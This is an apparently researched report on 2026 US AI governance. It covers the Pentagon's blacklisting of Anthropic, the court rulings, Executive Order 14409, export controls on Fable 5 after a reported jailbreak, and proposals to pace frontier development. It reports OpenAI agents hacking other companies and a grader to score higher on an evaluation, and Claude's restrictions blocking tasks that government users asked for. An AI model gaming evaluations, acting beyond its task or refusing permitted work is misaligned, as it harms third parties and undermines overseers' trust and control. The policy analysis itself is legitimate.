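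Lin thought that the government's behaviour contradicted its stated fear. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national defence a few days before he called it a threat. The government could answer that a refusal does the most damage when it comes from an essential supplier. That answer explains Hegseth's statements reasonably well, but it does not explain why Michael was close to a deal two days after he had described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, or why officials were discussing Anthropic's new Mythos model with the company by April.

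Anthropic's answer on surveillance is weaker. If current law allows the government to learn too much about its citizens, Congress should change the law, and a company's contract is a poor substitute. Still, any company may decline to sell a product for a particular use, and the Pentagon could have bought elsewhere. Lin never disputed the Pentagon's right to do that. The case before her was about whether the Pentagon could also damage Anthropic's business with other customers.

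### What the courts decided

On 26 March, Lin granted a preliminary injunction that blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the 2010 law. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, but did not ask it for an emergency stay. Both sides later agreed to pause that appeal.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the military buys AI during an active conflict. They did agree to hear the case quickly (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

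In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the 2010 law, since nothing suggested that Anthropic was an adversary planning sabotage. She found that the Pentagon had worked under the same two exclusions for two years without complaint, and that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. This is good but not conclusive evidence of retaliation, because the talks were also nearing a deadlock at about that time.

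A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and its contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The commerce secretary had just said that Anthropic and the government had settled their differences. Michael's statement had a legal basis despite Judge Lin's ruling, because she had no power over the designation under the 2018 law.

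The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk in Claude. He pointed out that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). He took seriously the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing a military operation to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). He concluded that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think Anthropic met the law's definition of a risk.

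Both courts can be right about the definitions. According to 杨's Chinese report, *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*, the majority did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic lacked a bad motive, because the 2018 law does not require one. The courts also worried about different failures. Lin addressed the claim that Anthropic could access a model and switch it off, but a model trained to refuse can fail a soldier without anyone intervening. The best-documented refusals, however, happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem.

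The rulings are much harder to reconcile on retaliation. Lin found that the government acted because Anthropic had criticised it in public. Katsas found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, and that the company's support for AI regulation played no part in the decision.

Other technology companies have reason to worry about the September ruling. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what now counts as a supply-chain risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the law when Congress had described the threats it meant to address.

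On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The judges had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that they would probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The Ninth Circuit appeal was still open in October. For now, Lin's judgment lets civilian agencies use Claude and protects Anthropic's ordinary business with defence contractors. The other designation keeps Claude out of the military's own systems and the work that contractors do for them.

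### Present authority and future AI

Someone who expects AI to change the world slowly, as electricity did, could have taken either side, because neither argument depended on a forecast. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because current models make too many mistakes, an objection that would weaken as models improve. Hegseth objected to giving a supplier a veto, which would apply equally to ordinary software.

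Expectations about future AI raised the stakes. In January 2026, during the talks, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A person who expects AI equivalent to a country of geniuses in a datacenter within a year or two will worry about what a government could do with it, and will see a contract signed now as a precedent. The same expectation should worry the government, because a company that could refuse it access to such a system would hold much of the state's power.

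Some people in Washington seem to have reasoned this way when Anthropic announced Mythos in April, a month after the designation. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, wrote that many there saw a private company developing a weapon and moving against the government. Ingram quotes Ball's view that making superintelligence is "a profoundly political act" in any society. But Mythos also made Anthropic look more useful to officials. The National Security Agency reportedly began using it that same month, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. In June the Commerce Department restricted the company's newest models under export-control law, which Lawfare considered a more plausible legal basis than the supply-chain designation.

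## Export controls on Claude models and the release review of 2026

The Trump administration had promised to leave AI companies alone, but in June 2026 it restricted Anthropic's newest models. Trump had revoked Biden's order, and David Sacks, who served as his AI czar, regarded licensing as regulatory capture, a way for the largest labs to shape the rules for their own benefit. By late June, White House officials were deciding which companies could try OpenAI's new model. The change took less than three months and was mostly a reaction to what one company's models could do.

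### Mythos Preview and the official view of risk

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems before others had a similar model.

Finding such flaws used to take rare and expensive skill, which limited how many people could attack a bank or a power company through a weakness nobody else knew about. A model with that skill can run in thousands of copies. It helps defenders too, but they need more time. An attacker can strike as soon as he knows how to exploit a flaw, while defenders have to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine, which may take a rural hospital months. Whoever gets the model first therefore has an advantage,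 and this gave officials with no interest in regulating AI a reason to care about release dates.

Officials could also check the danger for themselves. When a model finds what looks like a security flaw, an expert can test it by trying the attack, and the National Security Agency (NSA) employs many such experts. Nobody can test a forecast of superintelligence that way, so an official could take Mythos seriously without believing in an intelligence explosion.

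The first response was more testing. On 5 May the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release. The White House was already considering executive orders on AI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

### Executive Order 14409

Trump was due to sign an order on cyber threats from AI on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Sacks and other technology figures had reportedly called him. The draft asked companies to let the government examine a model for 90 days. The version Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, cut this to 30 days.

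Little else had changed, according to the lobbying firm BGR. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter period "a minor win for the tech industry". He said companies still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the NSA, the Treasury and CISA, the agency that protects civilian networks, 60 days to set up the review. They were to develop classified tests of how well a model can hack. The NSA's director would then consult other officials and decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer that chose to take part would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with officials to pick the "trusted partners",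 such as operators of critical infrastructure, that would get it early.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners receive the model, and the order sets no limit on how long those partners can have it before the public does. A company that followed the whole procedure could therefore wait much longer than a month to sell its product.

Trump's order sets its threshold by capability instead of computation, as Altman had preferred, but the threshold covers only hacking. Biden's order had also addressed biological weapons and models that copy themselves. Under Trump's order, a model that was very good at designing pathogens but bad at hacking would not be covered.

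There are sensible reasons to classify the tests. Published tests would show foreign hackers what the government fears most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. But if the tests are classified, a company can learn the threshold only if officials share it. One critic quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior to Frontier* objected that most AI company employees have no security clearance, so the people building the models could not read the rules for releasing them. The critic thought the executive order was a mistake and saw it as groundwork for licensing.

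Giving the decision to the NSA also reduced the role of CAISI, whose parent department is only consulted. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. The NSA knows more about hacking than any civilian agency, but it uses software flaws in its own spying, so it has reasons to want early access that have little to do with protecting the public.

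The section on frontier models ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Sacks had secured this disclaimer, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The next day, the lawyers Daily, Halse and colleagues noted in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) that the White House had also denied on social media that it was conducting oversight of AI models.

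### The release of Fable 5 and Amazon's warning

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a limited group and Fable 5 to the general public. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to block its hacking abilities.

According to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told the government about the date several times and heard no objection. Anthropic also said that the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5 before its release. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*, no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that broadly bypasses a model's safeguards.

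On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon's motive puzzled many people because it is a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon said only that governments often ask it about security risks and that it keeps those conversations private.

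Officials say they tried on Friday to get Anthropic to act. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (2026). A senior White House official told Politico that the administration imposed export controls reluctantly, after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. The official also said that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, an entertainment site that relayed the Politico report. Bessent reportedly told Amodei he was making a "bad decision".

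Some of the complaints were about courtesy as much as security. In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official familiar with the calls claimed that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached.

People close to Anthropic give a different account. They say the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. They also say executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, there was no retreat, and nobody refused to fix anything. Fortune (2026), which interviewed more than half a dozen people on various sides, also reports the 90-minute deadline. It relies on a source familiar with Anthropic for its claim that the warning came without notice.

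Anthropic said publicly that the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. The company showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She thought the government's reaction was far out of proportion, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day.

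Both sides may be describing the same conversation. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's first position was that "this is not a real issue" (*"They screwed us"*, 2026), which is close to what the company said publicly. An official who believes there is an emergency will hear that as a refusal to help, while the company may think it only corrected a mistake. If Politico's source is right, the NSA's check shows that the technique worked, but it does not address Anthropic's argument that attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

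The administration's claim that Anthropic failed to "honor" the executive order is harder to defend. Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, so on 9 June there was no procedure to follow. Several of Fox Business's sources said officials had made clear that Fable would be the first test of the order. That warning should have made Anthropic careful, but it did not specify what the company had to do to pass. Officials share the blame if, as Anthropic's side maintains, they raised no objection when they heard the release date.

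### An export order that cut off Americans

At about 5:30 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence to export or re-export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, or to transfer them within the country, and threatened penalties for non-compliance. The order covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export.

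The order still allowed American customers to use the models. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. It therefore suspended both models for everyone, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report summarised by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. The administration had worried about this before Fable came out. A couple of weeks earlier, it had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign organisation, which the White House said had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party, had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic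 said the customer was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had revoked its access without needing a threat. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a second worry, that China could copy the model through distillation, in which developers train a new model on a stronger one's answers.

Fear of foreign spies explains why the government might bar foreigners, but not why officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everybody. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. That concern applies to attackers of any nationality. The sequence of events supports the conclusion of Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that the administration wanted Fable off the market entirely and used export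 law because that was the tool it had.

Export law was poorly suited to the purpose. The regulations cover the release of particular technology or software, but a chatbot's customer never receives the model, only answers that do not exist until the customer asks for them. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's Executive Power blog points out that the Commerce Department has said such potential access does not count as a release. The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden rule that Trump's officials had rescinded in May 2025. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the directive. This made it harder for outsiders to judge the argument. The department lifted the controls before any court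 ruled on them.

### How the models returned

Three of Anthropic's senior technical staff were due to meet Commerce officials on Monday 15 June, and the company also planned to meet the CIA and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. In a letter that day, Lutnick wrote of "significant progress". He also said Anthropic had committed to working with the government on protocols and standards for assessing the security of AI models, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

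Four days later Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes the letter. By then Anthropic had added safeguards against the technique that Amazon's researchers had found. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, and some soon complained that it performed worse than before.

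Anthropic therefore made a technical repair and promised to cooperate on future assessments. The repair is roughly what Sacks said the administration had asked for on 12 June, so the controls achieved their stated aim. They may also have given the government some of the time it wanted. Executive Order 14409 had given several agencies 30 days, until 2 July, to act on their cyber defences, although no official has publicly connected the two dates. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

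### GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

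OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave about 20 companies a limited preview of GPT-5.6. Altman called this "bad news" on social media because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The company had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had told the government which partners were participating, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the partners. The difference matters because OpenAI would still have chosen its partners itself if it only reported them to the government.

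Axios reported on 8 July that the White House had cleared a general launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. OpenAI set the launch for the next day, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). The restriction had delayed the launch by 13 days. Officials had seen the model for about a month, then a few partners had used it, and then the public got it. This roughly followed the procedure in Trump's order, weeks before agencies had finished the framework meant to govern it.

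Anthropic's experience very likely influenced OpenAI, but OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to agree. It was selling a model with strong hacking abilities and would have suffered badly from an attack in the first week. It also said it supported broad access and would keep testing during the preview.

### The August framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the agencies had finished the framework by their deadline, but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day White House staff went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details, which left allied governments without them too. The administration was still withholding the framework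 in early November.

The case for classifying the tests does not extend to the whole framework. A foreign hacker gains nothing useful from knowing how long a review may take, which official signs the decision or how a company can contest it. Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn the criteria, which companies were covered or who the trusted partners were. Smaller AI labs complained that a trusted partner can build products on a new model before its competitors have seen it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warning that the government may be quietly deciding who gets this head start.

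In an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, listed what remained unknown about the framework. He asked which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

British officials had already faced the last of these questions. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the United States had reviewed them, "because they're American companies". The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration had reversed the request. The new position is friendlier to Britain,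 but the administration could change it again just as easily because no published rule sets out either position.

Open-weight models are the hardest part of Conner's first question. The executive order does not mention them. Its definition of a covered model depends only on hacking ability, so a developer planning to publish a model's weights could submit it for review like any other. But the June method would not work once the weights were published, because a developer cannot recall them the way Anthropic could switch off Fable, and American export rules generally exempt software that anyone can freely obtain. Officials worried about a strong open-weight model would have to stop it before publication, but the order makes cooperation voluntary at that stage.

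The best open-weight models also come from China, whose developers have no reason to submit them to the NSA. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), Washington seemed certain in July to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell them. Beijing was apparently considering its own export limits. The American restrictions could slow the training of later models but would not remove those already on people's computers. Early access for defenders is less useful if a free model with similar capabilities appears a few months later.

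### Testing the phrase "de facto licensing"

A licensing system is de facto when no law requires companies to get permission to release a model, but they cannot safely release one without it. Executive Order 14409 meets the first condition, since its disclaimer rules out any mandatory permit under the section it covers.

The disclaimer protects companies less than it appears to. It limits only the section on frontier models, and the Commerce Department acted on 12 June under export law, which that section does not cover. The order's general provisions also give nobody a right to enforce it in court, so Anthropic could not have sued the government for ignoring the disclaimer. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that this is how Trump's administration usually regulates, through broad discretion that bypasses ordinary rules, and that commentators were wrong to see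 the order as a change of approach.

The strongest evidence that companies need permission comes from the administration. The day after the export order, an official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration until the government's systems were secure enough. Two weeks later, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for clearance. A person familiar with the matter had already predicted that companies would not "screw with the White House". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from a right-leaning think tank, called the system "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and Conner, on the left, reached much the same view.

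The administration replies that it has licensed nothing. Its officials say that Trump does not want to hurt the industry, that they had no choice over Fable, and that other models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of Mythos. Commerce had a warning about a specific product, asked the company to fix it, and lifted the controls 18 days later. On this account, the June order was like a recall of a dangerous car, which a government can order without licensing each new design. OpenAI's description of its preview as voluntary supports the administration's position.

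The comparison works for Fable, which was already on sale, but is less convincing for GPT-5.6, which officials restricted before its launch. And when the government recalls a product without having published standards, the next company has good reason to ask before releasing its own. The phrase is fair only for the few American companies whose models match Mythos, since the rest of the industry mostly releases models as it chooses. Even for those few, it rests on two cases. Nobody knows what would happen if OpenAI or Google refused a request and released its model anyway.

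A real licensing system would give companies some protections that this one lacks. The agency Altman proposed in 2023 would have had safety standards and outside auditors. Anthropic said after losing Fable that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need power to restrict a model temporarily, but he would add mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Several bills now include versions of these safeguards.

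His greatest fear is favouritism, such as a president secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or delaying a company while a rival in which the president's family has invested goes ahead. He offers no evidence that either has happened. But secrecy would make such abuse difficult to detect, and the government was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's blacklist. Sacks denied any link between that dispute and the export order. However, a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, without a perfect defence against jailbreaks, the solution might be an "attitude fix" at Anthropic. OpenAI's experience is evidence against simple favouritism, because it was on much better terms with the White House and still had to wait. But OpenAI had about 20 customers using its model during its 13-day wait, while Anthropic had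 no customers using either of its models for two of the nearly three weeks it waited.

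## The companies' call to slow down and the White House accord

In June 2026 a Trump administration order led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, and officials then had OpenAI hold back the general release of GPT-5.6. A month later, more than a thousand people at the leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare for the harder step of slowing AI development itself. Keeping a model from customers does not slow development, because the company can still use the model internally to build the next one. The employees called their idea pacing, meaning limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. In September the heads of several companies also backed pacing. President Trump rejected the idea, and later that month he and six executives signed an accord that did not limit the speed of AI development.

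### The July letter

The employees published their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of AI research. These might include a way to check how much computing power a rival is using to train a new model without exposing the rival's trade secrets. The employees wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

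Mowshowitz reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stressed that its signers ask only for the ability to slow down later. Nolan (2026) read it the same way in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

Reports give different numbers of signatures because people kept signing. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 on the first day, and Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August, and the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the total at about 1,337.

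Most employees did not sign the letter. Mowshowitz quotes a count from the first evening, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. But many signatories were senior, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's xAI was the only conspicuous absence.

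A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Its agents had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that OpenAI had paused model training because of it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

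The letter's wording let people with very different views sign it. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks companies must coordinate a slowdown for humanity to survive, while one of his colleagues signed despite opposing any halt. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, who had joined OpenAI by then, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

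Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean either the hacking that had just happened or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and had increased support for the letter. The ambiguity also made the letter easier for officials to set aside, because they could agree that new risks deserve attention without accepting that AI might kill everyone.

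### Amodei's September essay

Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must start now to slow the pace at which they improve their models. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Amodei's company, Anthropic, had resigned that week and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

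Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

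His second reason is based on real events, but the disaster he fears is a prediction. Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt in July and that the economic damage was minimal. His conclusion depends on assuming that the agents' abilities will grow quickly and that their behaviour will not improve. Both are possible, and similar but milder incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, make it harder to blame one careless firm. Under Kapoor and Narayanan's test, a government that forced companies to slow down would still be acting on predicted harm and would need a strong justification.

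Amodei also had to explain why he had not wanted a slowdown earlier. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. He thinks a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study these behaviours directly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if companies spend the time on safety.

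His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. The evaluators, from groups such as the testing organisation METR, would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Nolan reports that they can publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors inside some large banks. Those supervisors have legal powers, however, while Anthropic's evaluators have access because the company agreed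 to it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, reported that this work had begun.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race produces bad results but did not want Amodei to decide the pace. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, was preparing to sell shares and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in the lead has an obvious reason to favor a rule that slows everyone down, and Amodei himself presents coordinated pacing as a way for developers to slow down without losing commercial ground. But a leader that expects to pull further ahead also gives something up by slowing down, and Anthropic let the evaluators in before any rival had done the same. Amodei's motives are probably mixed, but the case for outside evaluators does not depend on them.

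### Who agreed and who did not

Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk wrote only "Dario is right", according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella to the leaders who agreed that weekend. A few days earlier, Pachocki had said that no lab had solved alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed.

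These replies committed the companies to very different things. Altman promised outside evaluators, which people can check. Musk promised nothing.

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, had dissented two days before the essay appeared. Nvidia sells the processors that companies use to train AI, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales, but this does not make Huang wrong. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is not on Parekh's list of leaders who agreed, even though his chief scientist had signed the July letter.

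The industry had already divided in July over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That month, a group of companies published an open letter defending such models as part of a long tradition of learning from and improving on existing technology. Willison noticed that Anthropic had not signed. Three days later, Anthropic published its own position, in which Amodei warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments building stronger models than America's. He wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation but said Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights.

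The two July letters conflict in practice, though a person could consistently support open models today and still want a way to slow down later. Evaluators can watch a few large companies but not everyone who downloads a model and improves it. The stronger the freely available models are, the less a slowdown at the leading companies achieves. Supporters of open weights can reply that a pacing agreement would leave a handful of companies in control of the best AI and let them decide when everyone else may catch up.

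### The answer from Trump and Sacks

Reporters asked Trump about the proposal the next day at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He conceded that some guardrails were possible, but said "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 14 September he called the concern a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Grech noted three days later that neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the position they had just taken.

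Trump's argument about China deserves a serious answer, because Amodei shares its main premise, that it would be very dangerous for an authoritarian state to build the most powerful AI first. They disagree about whether America can slow down without losing its lead. Trump's claim that the dangers would not happen was weaker. Nobody can rule out that he is right about extinction, but AI agents had already broken into other companies' computers that summer.

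David Sacks gave a different answer, saying that companies wanting to slow down were free to do so on their own. No law forced Anthropic to train a more powerful model, and an executive who thinks the work endangers humanity can stop doing it. Critics of the companies often ask why they don't stop. The companies answer that by slowing down alone they would lose their position without making anybody safer.

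### Why a company may race even if it wants to slow down

Suppose two companies, A and B, lead the industry, and each must choose between slowing down and racing. In the table below, the first number in each pair shows how good the outcome is for A, and the second shows how good it is for B. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
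| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both companies race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios applied to the labs in July.

Sacks offered the companies a freedom they already had, which leaves their payoffs unchanged. A government could change the payoffs by fining any company that raced. A fine worth 2 would lower a company's payoff from racing from 4 to 2 if the other slowed down, and from 1 to −1 if the other raced. Each company would then do better by slowing down, whatever the other did.

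Companies might also slow down without a fine if they face the same choice repeatedly and can see what their rivals do. If they choose every month, and A slows down only until it catches B racing, B gains 1 for each month it races unnoticed, because it gets 4 instead of 3. Once A notices and starts racing too, B loses 2 a month, because it gets 1 instead of 3. If A takes six months to notice, B gains 6, and it takes three months of both companies racing to cancel that gain. If A notices within a month, B gains only 1, which it loses in two weeks.

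In a June essay on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to Lawfare. The arrangement would break down if six months of cheating gave one side an AI that improved itself so far that no one could catch up, because the other side could no longer punish the cheating by racing. This is why Amodei treats evaluators as the foundation of the whole plan.

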